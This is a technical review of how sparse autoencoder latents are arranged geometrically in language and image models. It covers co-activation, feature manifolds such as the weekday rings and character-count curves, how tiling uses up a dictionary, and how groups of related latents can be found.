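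A more detailed plot by Li and colleagues gives some evidence that the model contributes to the link between firing together and pointing the same way. For each latent, they found the neighbours with the highest cosine similarity and calculated phi for each pair. Closer neighbours had higher phi than more distant ones, but the effect was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. If the SAE's design alone produced the link, it should be about equally strong in both layers. Differences between the two SAEs, such as their L0, could also explain part of the gap between layers.

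### How an SAE can create the link itself

A latent fires when the inner product of its encoder vector with the input, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩, is large enough. If inputs vary equally in all directions, the correlation between ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ and ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ equals the cosine between the two encoder vectors. If each latent's encoder and decoder vectors also point the same way, the correlation equals the cosine between the decoder vectors too, so latents with similar decoder directions tend to respond to the same inputs.

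Latents with similar encoder vectors can fire together often even if the inputs have no structure. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian noise, two latents each fire on 1 per cent of them, and their encoder vectors have a cosine of 0.5. The two latents would fire together on about 0.13 per cent of inputs, 13 times as often as if they were independent.

How far this applies depends on how closely encoders match decoders. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which helps prevent latents that never fire. The two start with the same directions, but training can make them differ, as in Bal's close matches that never fired.

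One reason latents with similar directions may not fire together is that they compete to reconstruct the same part of the input. Suppose an input lies along dᵢ with strength z, and latent j's direction, dⱼ, has a cosine of c with dᵢ. If both latents fire in proportion to their match with the input, they add z·dᵢ and cz·dⱼ to the reconstruction. The reconstruction's component along dᵢ is then z(1 + c²), which is 25 per cent too large when c is 0.5. The second latent also uses up part of the sparsity budget. Training can lower the loss by raising one latent's threshold or by making the two latents' encoder vectors or decoder directions less similar.

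*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) shows that the balance depends on how the SAE selects latents. A standard SAE compares the input with all its encoder vectors at once. The paper's alternative, MP-SAE, picks the latent that best matches the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what is left. In the example above, nothing would be left after the first step, so the second latent would not fire, however close its direction was.

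The paper compares the two kinds of SAE using the Babel score, which is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one latent and a set of others. Standard SAEs had lower scores across the whole dictionary, so their directions overlapped less overall, but MP-SAE had lower scores among latents that fired on the same input. The same pattern held for image models and for a small language model trained on children's stories. Changing only the SAE thus changed whether latents that fire together also overlap in direction. But the score depends on the worst case and counts opposite directions as overlap, so it does not show how strong the relation is for a typical pair.

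An experiment with artificial data in the same paper shows more directly how SAE training can create similarity. The data contained 20 concepts in a hierarchy, and a "child" concept was active only when its "parent" was. In one version, all the true directions were perpendicular, but standard ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs learned child directions that leaned towards their parents. The parent latents still fired alongside the children, but too weakly, because the child latents already supplied part of the parent direction. An analyst who looked only at the dictionary would find latents that fire together and have similar directions, although the true directions were unrelated. MP-SAE recovered the perpendicular directions.

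Latents from different dictionaries do not compete, so comparing them shows how direction relates to firing without the effect of competition. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 latents. In one pair with high cosine similarity between decoder directions, both latents fire strongly on the same inputs and promote similar next tokens, which would make them redundant within a single SAE.

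None of this fully explains the result for Gemma, because two latents can share a 256-token block without firing on the same token. A shared component for the context, such as "this is code", could explain the longer-range link, because latents that include it would have similar directions and fire in the same blocks. The model would supply this component, and the SAE would spread it over many latents. Removing the average difference between code and other text from the decoder directions and repeating the comparison would test this.

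### A weaker result in an image model

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) tested whether latents that fire together point in similar directions, using an SAE for DINOv2, an image model. Across pairs of latents, the correlation between co-activation and similarity of direction was 0.28, so one accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the other. The paper concludes that co-activation has some influence on the geometry but does not dominate it.

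The paper also looked for groups in the eigenvalues of the co-activation matrix. Clearly separate groups would produce a few large eigenvalues followed by a gap, but the values declined smoothly. On a UMAP plot of the decoder directions, links between the latents that most often fired together formed a tangle across the whole map.

This result and the Gemma result can both be true because the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues measured whether broad groups of latents matched better than chance, while the DINOv2 study measured how well direction predicts co-activation for individual pairs. A relation that is weak for individual pairs can still be clear between groups of thousands of latents. The studies also used different kinds of data, windows and measures of co-activation. The DINOv2 study used joint activation rather than phi, so frequently active latents may have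 had more influence on its result.

Some smaller sets of DINOv2 latents did have similar directions. The 50 latents most important for dividing an image into objects all responded to outlines, and their directions formed a tight cluster. Other latents, such as those for white and black shirts, pointed in nearly opposite directions. A photograph could easily show both shirts on different people, so latents with opposite directions can still fire together within a larger window.

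Latents that point in opposite directions might fire on the same token. Gao and colleagues often found pairs with a cosine close to −1 among the ten most frequently active latents in their GPT-2 SAEs. They suspect that the less frequent latent cancels unwanted activations of the other, which requires both to fire at once. Sun and colleagues instead explain such pairs as latents that represent opposite sides of one axis. Counting how often both latents fire on the same token would help decide between the two explanations.

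### The search for parallelograms

Li and colleagues also looked for relations within groups of four latents. In older work on word vectors, the difference between "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as that between "king" and "queen", so the four words formed a parallelogram. If an SAE has latents a, b, c and d for such words, we would expect b − a ≈ d − c. If the differences have the same direction but different lengths, the shape is a trapezoid. Li and colleagues called both shapes "crystals".

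To find these shapes, they calculated the difference between every pair of latents and clustered the results. Most of what they found was noise. To find out why, they focused on the first two layers, where many latents represent single words. They then examined the model's own activations, instead of SAE latents, for pairs of words with a known relation, such as countries and their capitals. The shapes in these activations were also poor. Word length was the largest source of variation in the differences. For example, "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", which distorts the shape.

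They removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. After this projection, the country and capital pairs formed much cleaner trapezoids. This is evidence about the model's activations, not about the dictionary. Because LDA uses the labels, it can make groups look separate when there are many dimensions and few examples. The shapes are convincing only if they also appear for word pairs not used to fit the projection.

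Factors other than word length may also prevent parallelograms in the dictionary. Decoder directions all have length one, so they lie on a sphere, and any parallelogram with its four corners on a sphere is a rectangle. An exact match would therefore require the "male to female" difference to be perpendicular to the "commoner to royal" difference. The dictionary may also have no "queen" latent, if it represents the word with separate latents for "royal" and "female". In that case, the absence of a parallelogram would show that the SAE had separated the two concepts successfully.

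### The overall shape of the dictionary

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues treated the decoder directions as a cloud of points and measured how widely it spreads along each of its main axes. The eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix give the variance along these axes, from largest to smallest. In a perfectly round cloud, they would be nearly equal. Instead, they fell roughly as a power law:

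λₖ ∝ k^α

Here λₖ is the k-th largest eigenvalue, and α is the slope of a line fitted to the 100 largest eigenvalues on a log-log plot. The slope was −0.47 in layer 12, −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24. At these slopes, the variance along the first axis would be about 9 times the variance along the hundredth in layer 12, and about 3 times in the other two layers. For a round random cloud of the same size, the ratio would be about 1.1.

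Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions. However, the cloud shows where the SAE placed its latents, not how the model's activations vary. Li and colleagues found a much weaker power law in the activations themselves, so the dictionary does not simply copy their shape. *Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that SAEs assign more latents to directions in which activations vary most, because errors there increase the loss more. This could make the dictionary more uneven than the activations. Feature splitting could add to the effect, since common subjects receive many latents with similar directions.

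*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found power laws in other dictionaries, with steeper slopes of −0.54 to −0.72. The fits explained about 92 per cent of the variation, so a power law summarises the data well, but other smooth curves could also fit. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) notes that similar patterns occur in many neural systems and often in natural data, and that how they form is poorly understood. A power law is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to how a language model organises concepts.

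Li and colleagues also asked whether the points form clumps within this elongated cloud. They estimated the cloud's entropy from the distance between each point and its k-th nearest neighbour, and compared it with the entropy of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with its covariance, so a large gap between the two indicates clumping. They concluded that the latents are strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers.

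This result is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues define the gap as "clustering entropy" but then describe it as reduced in the layers where clustering is strongest, although by their definition it should be larger there. Their printed formula for the Gaussian's entropy also adds log λᵢ for each eigenvalue, where the standard formula adds half of that. If the calculation contained the same error, differences in the overall size of the cloud could look like differences in clustering. They also say they have not explained why the structure forms at any of the three scales.

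### Two subspaces

Gao and colleagues looked for a different large-scale division. If a model keeps two kinds of features in separate subspaces, each latent should read from only one subspace. With the right axes and order of latents, the matrix of encoder vectors would then consist of two blocks, with zeros elsewhere.

To look for such blocks, they used singular value decomposition to find a set of perpendicular axes for the encoder vectors, then sorted the latents by how strongly they project onto each axis. They found two "fuzzily separated" subspaces. About 25 per cent of the latents read mostly from a subspace with 25 per cent of the dimensions, and the other 75 per cent read mostly from the remaining dimensions.

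Gao and colleagues also calculated the effective number of distinct tokens on which each latent fires, which equals m if the latent responds equally to m different tokens. This number was below 100 for every latent in the smaller set but as high as 1,000 for some in the larger one. The smaller subspace may therefore hold information about which token the model is reading, while the larger one may also hold information about context.

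The division could partly result from the method. Latents in the smaller set tend to have longer encoder vectors, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this difference can help the decomposition separate the two sets. Scaling all encoder vectors to the same length before the decomposition would show how much of the division remains. Encoder vectors also determine when latents fire, so some connection between subspace and firing is unsurprising. Repeating the analysis with decoder directions would test whether the two sets also differ in what they add to the reconstruction.

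## How several latents cover one continuous or circular variable

Some latents have similar directions because each covers a different part of the same variable, like the seven weekday latents in the invented shop dictionary. A feature manifold is the curve or surface on which a model represents such a variable. Latents tile the manifold if each one fires on a different part of it.

### How many latents a circle needs

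Suppose a model's activations lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has N latents with evenly spaced directions around it. Only the latent nearest to each point fires, at the strength that gives the smallest error. If the point is at an angle θ from that latent's direction, the squared error is sin²θ. Averaging over the latent's arc, from −π/N to π/N, gives

mean squared error = 1/2 − N sin(2π/N)/(4π)

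For large N this is close to π²/(3N²), so doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter.

Four latents can reconstruct the circle with zero error if two may fire at once. Their directions point right, left, up and down, and the two activations are the absolute values of the point's coordinates. If the SAE's loss includes a penalty of λ for each active latent, the four-latent code has a loss of 2λ and a tiling has a loss of λ plus its error, so the tiling has the lower loss when its error is less than λ. At λ = 0.02, the loss is 0.04 for the four-latent code, 0.07 for eight tiles and 0.026 for 24 tiles. The model's circle is the same in all three cases, so the choice between axes and tiles comes from the SAE's penalty and the number of latents available for the circle.

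An L1 penalty instead grows with the sum of the activations. Two latents on either side of a point can then reconstruct it together with little increase in the penalty. The last column of the table shows the average sum of their activations when they reconstruct the point exactly.

| Latents | Cosine between neighbours | Error with one active | Sum of activations with two active |
|---|---|---|---|
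| 4 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.006 | 1.01 |

Adding latents therefore keeps lowering an L1 loss, but by less each time. A real encoder has only one layer and cannot compute the best activations exactly, so its sums and errors will differ somewhat from these.

When only one latent fires per point, neighbouring tiles never fire together, even when their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Their directions are similar because they cover nearby parts of the circle, and they fire separately because a second active latent would add more to the sparsity penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error. A search for latents that fire on the same token would miss the group. Comparing directions would find it, but the group could be mistaken for the fragments of one concept that Zhang and Wang described, which also have similar directions and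 fire separately. Unlike those fragments, tiles are ordered by the value of a variable.

### When tiles use up the dictionary

If a common variable can always use another latent, it may take latents that rarer features need. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They treat training as a decision about how many latents nᵢ to give each feature i, so as to minimise

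Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is present, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on those inputs. The model assumes that each latent helps represent only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that feature absorption breaks the first assumption and superposition breaks the second.

A feature with a single direction can use only one latent. If all features were like this, a dictionary of N latents would represent the N most common ones. A manifold can use more than one latent, and if it is common, its frequency can make up for the small gain from each additional latent, as in feature splitting.

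Michaud and colleagues modelled how the number of features represented changes with the number of latents, N. They assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide would represent only about five times as many features. One manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was far below α, 100 million latents covered 3 million features.

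Whether real dictionaries are in this regime depends on α and β, and neither is known. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire, found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is −(1+α), so slopes this shallow would make α negative, which would put the SAEs in the harmless regime for any positive β. Splitting and tiling also change how often latents fire, so firing rates are an uncertain guide to feature frequencies.

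To estimate β, they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling slowly up to at least 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05. But when they let the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a feature's strength varied, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, the same ratio as in the four-latent code for a circle.

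The rule for when a latent fires in these SAEs probably explains the difference. If a ReLU latent's threshold is low enough for it to fire on a point at distance 0.5 directly in line with the encoder vector, it also fires on points at distance 2 that are up to 75 degrees away on either side. A threshold high enough to limit the latent to a narrow range of angles would make it miss the weak examples. JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, also use thresholds, and they levelled off in the same way. TopK SAEs choose which latents fire by comparing them with each other, so in principle they can divide a circle by angle at every strength. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that TopK latents do separate points by angle. It calls the break-up of a manifold into many latents "shattering".

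Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in real dictionaries by measuring each latent's highest cosine with any other, since densely packed tiles should have very close neighbours. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, these values were well above those of random directions, but few were extremely high. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined closely, every such neighbour was dead, meaning that it never fired in more than 250 million tokens, so these pairs are left over from training and do not tile anything in use. Many of the latents in these pairs that still fire do so on single digits or letters, and Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold before the sparsity penalty removed one of each pair.

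An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had many more very close neighbours. These latents may each cover part of one variable, or they may be duplicates, since an L1 penalty does little to prevent two latents from splitting one activation between them.

The Gemma result does not rule out groups of latents spaced widely over a manifold. On a circle, neighbouring latents reach a cosine of 0.97 only when about 26 latents share it, so this check would not detect a ring of seven. Even a thousand latents scattered over a sphere in six-dimensional space would typically fall short of that threshold, with nearest neighbours at a cosine of about 0.94. High-dimensional spheres were also the manifolds on which the loss fell most slowly.

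### The rings of weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used tiling to search for manifolds. They reasoned that a sparsity penalty discourages reconstructing a two-dimensional feature from two latents that always fire together, so a wide SAE should learn many latents in the feature's plane. Neighbouring latents would have high cosine similarity, so clustering the dictionary by cosine similarity should put them all in one group.

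"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" divided the roughly 25,000 latents of an SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters, then rebuilt the activations from each cluster's latents alone and plotted them. One cluster showed the days of the week on a ring in calendar order, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. The paper also found rings for days and months in Mistral 7B. The word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

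For Mistral, they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine below 0.5 and treated each connected set as a cluster. This method can keep a ring of latents in one cluster even though latents on opposite sides point in opposite directions. The seven days in the shop dictionary would stay connected because adjacent days have a cosine of 0.62. Five evenly spaced latents in a plane would all be separated, since adjacent ones have a cosine of only 0.31. Real weekday latents can also share a component outside the plane, which raises all their cosines.

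A two-dimensional plot does not prove that a feature needs two dimensions. Engels and colleagues therefore define a feature as reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts a and b in one of two ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. The feature is then "separable".
- The parts are never active together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog. The feature is then a "mixture".

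A circle is neither. Its horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one down to two values, so the two are not independent, and no straight line contains a large share of its points. Since real data never fit such definitions exactly, Engels and colleagues measure two degrees of reducibility:

S = min over rotations of I(a; b)

M = max over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²])

S is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates across all rotations. M is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band (ε = 0.1) around a line. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M.

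When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S · (1 − M), the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They had already picked out these rings by eye, so the ranking supports their choice but is not an independent discovery. Combining the two indices in another way put the months 105th. Most of the other high-scoring clusters had no clear interpretation. The researchers do not know whether interpretable features of this kind are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering missed them.

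The indices also hardly distinguish a continuous ring from separate points arranged in a ring. Points spread evenly around a circle have an M of about 0.22. Seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon have an M of about 0.29, because a line can pass through at most two of the seven, while an artificial mixture in the paper scored 0.64.

### What the model does with the ring

GPT-2 has all three rings, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. A ring in a dictionary is therefore no evidence that the model can calculate with it. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, so Engels and colleagues tested whether these two models use their rings.

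They fitted a linear map from activations at the day or month word to positions on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position and replaced everything outside the circular plane with its average, which removes other copies of the same information. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also placed the activation at other angles and distances from the centre, and the angle determined which answer the model gave.

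The plane found by clustering SAE latents worked nearly as well as a circle fitted directly to the activations. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the activation in the SAE plane put the new answer's score 2.01 above the original's on average, compared with 2.58 for the directly fitted circle. When both layer 8 circles were applied to layer 6, the SAE circle still put the new answer ahead by 2.32, while the directly fitted one had almost no effect. Clustering the latents thus found a plane that Mistral uses and that stays useful across nearby layers.

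This does not show that the models add by rotating around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced the calculation in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of the two models. Llama 3.1 8B also has circles at the words for days and months, but it combines the two inputs at the final token of the question, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February.

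Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from a months question into an addition problem. The model then gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and never answered with a month. At the final token, the answer's position on a circle became readable only from about layer 22, although the model had already combined the inputs at layer 18. In this model, the ring seems to identify which day or month the question is about, and the arithmetic happens elsewhere.

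It is also doubtful whether the weekday ring is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday, as if the ring represented time within the week. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

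They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the ring barely changed the predicted hour. Moving it the same distance along the part of the early-to-late difference that lies outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues also steered the activation around the whole ring at an early layer. The output changed little near each day's position and quickly between days. Activations for weekdays in ordinary web text formed seven clusters with few points between them. These results are evidence that the model represents the weekdays as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

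If activations occur only at seven points, seven latents can reconstruct them without error, and an eighth in the same plane would not reduce the error. In that case, the error formula for a continuous circle does not apply, and the dictionary cannot keep dividing the circle into smaller tiles. The days are still ordered, but each latent is a complete detector for one day. "Weekend" and "winter" in Mistral are exceptions, since they are separate words that fall between the main points.

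### Latents that count characters

The number of characters in a line of text has no such gaps. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks this number. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict a line break when the next word no longer fits. It receives only tokens, so it has to work out how many characters the line contains, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is.

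In a dictionary of 10 million latents, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that each fire over a range of character counts. Neighbouring ranges overlap. For example, one latent covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count increases. For most counts, two or three of these latents are active, as in the code that an L1 penalty favours on a circle. Their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between the centres of their ranges.

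To see the curve that these latents cover, the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation between them. Rebuilding the activations from the ten latents alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

Along this curve, neighbouring latents have positive cosines with each other, more distant latents have negative cosines, and latents still farther apart have positive cosines again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing" and show that it results from fitting many distinguishable values into a few dimensions. A simple simulation, in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attract their neighbours and repel all others, produces the same pattern. A positive cosine between two such latents therefore doesn't prove that their ranges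 are adjacent.

Storing the count on a curve rather than a straight line helps the model compare it with the line width, though a linear probe predicts the count well, with an R² of 0.985. An attention head compares two vectors by transforming each and taking their inner product. If the count and the line width were positions on a line, this product would just grow with both. On a curve, the head can rotate one set of positions relative to the other, so that the product peaks when the count is slightly below the width.

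Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that transform the vectors for character counts and line widths so that they can be compared. Before the transformation, count and width vectors have cosines of at most about 0.25, and the best matches are between equal values. Afterwards, a count has a cosine of nearly 1 with a slightly larger width. The head then attends to the previous line break, which indicates that the end of the line is near. Several heads use different offsets between count and width, and together they estimate the remaining space more finely than any one of them could.

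The researchers used two interventions to test whether the model depends on the curve. Removing the curve's six-dimensional subspace in an early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt with a 42-character last line, they replaced the part of the activation that represents the count with the average for other counts, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. These results are more specific than the weekday evidence because they connect the curve both to a behaviour and to the heads that perform the comparison. But the second test used a single prompt, and both interventions changed the curve's subspace, not the individual latents.

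The latents were still essential for finding the curve. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes alone, but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. Examining the latents one at a time didn't help much either. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only when the researchers plotted their activity against the character count. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found latents with similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models, though their automatic labels often didn't reflect their role in counting.

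Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether wider dictionaries cut this curve into smaller pieces, as Michaud and colleagues feared. In dictionaries of three sizes, the latents covered very similar, gradually widening ranges. The researchers suggest that the start of the line, where the count is zero, determines where these ranges fall. A circle has no starting point, so the ranges covering it can be rotated by any amount. The model's imprecision may also limit the benefit of narrower ranges, since even probes trained to read the count were typically off by about five characters.

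The count latents did split in another way, with additional latents that combine the count with a second variable instead of measuring it more finely. Three latents fire over roughly the same range, 20 to 45 characters, but one does so at every line width, one mainly in wide lines, and one mainly when the end of the line is near.

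## How completely dictionaries recover continuous variables, and how the groups are found

Researchers found the rings and curves described so far by clustering latents by direction or by plotting them against a quantity they already had in mind. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied how completely an SAE recovers a continuous variable. They also looked for a way to find the variable's latents without knowing the variable beforehand.

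### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues treat an activation vector as a sum of points on several manifolds:

x = Σ mᵢ, summed over the manifolds i in S

Here mᵢ is a point on manifold i, and S is the small set of manifolds active on the token. For "It's 9 am on Tuesday", one point might give the day and another the time. If every manifold is a straight ray from zero, the formula becomes the usual sum of feature directions with varying strengths. Bhalla and colleagues use it as a working model and don't claim that real networks follow it exactly.

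How many latents a manifold needs depends on k, the dimension of the flat space that contains it. A single number gives a position on a circle, but the circle lies in a plane, so k is 2. An SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of at most k latents reconstructs every point on it with little error. Otherwise it tiles the manifold, in one of two ways:

| | Latents for the whole manifold | Latents active at one point |
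|---|---|---|
| Capture | about k | the same group everywhere |
| Shattering | many more than k | one or a few, with almost no overlap between regions |
| Dilution | many more than k | several partly redundant ones, many of them shared with nearby points |

All three can reconstruct the activations well, but they differ in how much a single latent reveals. Each latent is a coordinate of the whole variable under capture, whereas under shattering it detects only one region, as the weekday latents in the shop dictionary do.

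### What the recovery theorem requires

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealized encoder captures the manifold, with an error proportional to the SAE's own, if four conditions hold. The manifold must lie in a k-dimensional flat space, and the dictionary must contain k latents whose directions span that space. The SAE must reconstruct the manifold well. The absolute cosine between any two latents in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1).

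The second condition assumes the group of latents, so the theorem does not show that training would produce one. The idealized encoder also differs from an ordinary SAE's because it picks latents one at a time, as MP-SAE does.

The limit on cosines is strict, at 0.33 for a circle and 0.09 for a curve in six dimensions, such as the one for character counts. Among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions, the closest pair would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.38, and real dictionaries contain many pairs above 0.7. The theorem also allows negative activations, which SAEs do not have. Without them, a circle around zero needs at least three latents, and two of them must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, so no ordinary SAE can meet the condition for such a circle. Capture could still happen when the conditions fail, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

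### A benchmark with known manifolds

To test the three regimes on data where the answer is known, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 artificial manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They scaled them all to the same average size and placed each in a random orientation in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of points on four randomly chosen manifolds, plus very slight noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and an L0 between 3 and 25 on this data.

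For each manifold, they selected the n latents whose decoder directions best fitted its contributions. They kept only those latents' activations and measured R², the share of the variation in the true contributions that these activations reproduced. A high R² with n close to k indicates that these latents capture the manifold.

Capture was best at an intermediate L0. With fewer active latents, the SAE used the same latents for unrelated manifolds and broke up each manifold. With more, many redundant latents fired at each point.

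The exact optimum is less clear. The paper puts it at an L0 of about 4, which is one latent per active manifold. But the four manifolds in a data point need 10 or 11 dimensions on average, so four active latents cannot capture them all. The statistical links between latents, described below, matched the true manifolds best at an L0 of 8 to 16, a range that fits the definition better.

The benchmark may also be easier than a real model because its manifolds don't meet the paper's definition of superposition, which requires them to need more dimensions than the space has. Going by the dimensions of the eight shapes, the 48 manifolds need 126 dimensions and the space has 128, although the manifolds still overlap because their orientations are random.

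### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and analysed the 16 that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. These were L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first part of the dictionary must also work as a smaller dictionary.

They found manifolds in the model by varying one quantity in a fixed sentence, such as "They are 40 years old". Under PCA, temperatures lay along a line, years on a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. They then repeated the R² test. Averaged over manifolds and SAEs, R² kept rising as they added latents and levelled off only well beyond k. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

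Some of the additional latents may encode the time of day, which also varies across the weekday prompts. An SAE that captured the weekday with two or three latents would still need others for the time, and the test would count them all.

Plotting each latent's activation against the variable, which gives what neuroscientists call a tuning curve, shows more clearly how the latent responds. Many latents responded smoothly over a limited range. For example, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a cold-weather latent that fires at one end of the temperature manifold and an extreme-heat latent that fires at the other.

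When the variable was the year, most SAEs had some latents that fired every ten years, on a particular last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. A last-digit latent responds to points all along the century, so it is not really a tile. Together, the two kinds resemble a written number, in which one digit gives the decade and another gives the year within it. This code needs far fewer latents than a code with one latent for each year.

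The type of SAE also affects the shape of the tiles. Bhalla and colleagues found that L1 SAEs divided the space around the weekday manifold with straight boundaries, whereas TopK SAEs divided it by angle. Consistent with this, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that each type favours concepts that fit its built-in geometric assumptions. Even so, positions on a given manifold were much more consistent across the different SAEs than individual latents were. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents which change from one training run to the next concentrate in subspaces that recur.

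### Redundant latents without a curve

Groups of many overlapping latents can form around a single straight direction as well as along a curved variable, as Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Many language models produce a few extremely large activation values, especially at the first token of a text. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the activation variance along one axis.

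One latent is enough to represent that axis, but several latents that point partly along it can do so equally well if their other components cancel out. TopK does not penalize the size of activations, so it does not favour the single latent. Each SAE that Delisle and Tan trained had between 38 and 106 of these partly aligned latents.

This probably does not explain the result for Llama. In Llama 3.1 8B, the dominant axis accounts for 97 per cent of the variance with the first token included but only 3 per cent without it, and Bhalla and colleagues measured their manifolds at the last token of each prompt. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the axis accounts for 99.7 per cent even without the first token, so the problem could easily arise there. Their Qwen SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the axis. A high reconstruction score therefore does not guarantee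 that an SAE has represented a manifold well.

### The Ising model

If one variable is spread over many latents, someone has to work out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model for this, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It ignores how strongly each latent fires and records only sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and sᵢ = −1 if it isn't. The probability of a whole pattern of firing is

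p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, given the state of all the other latents. If it is zero, the two are independent given the others.

For a dictionary of only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula:

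J = ¼ ln(n_AB · n₀ / (n_A only · n_B only))

In the earlier example of 10,000 tokens, latents A and B fired together on 50 tokens, A alone on 50, B alone on 150 and neither on 9,750. This gives J = ¼ ln 65, or about 1.04. If A and B had fired together on only the 2 tokens expected by chance, J would be zero.

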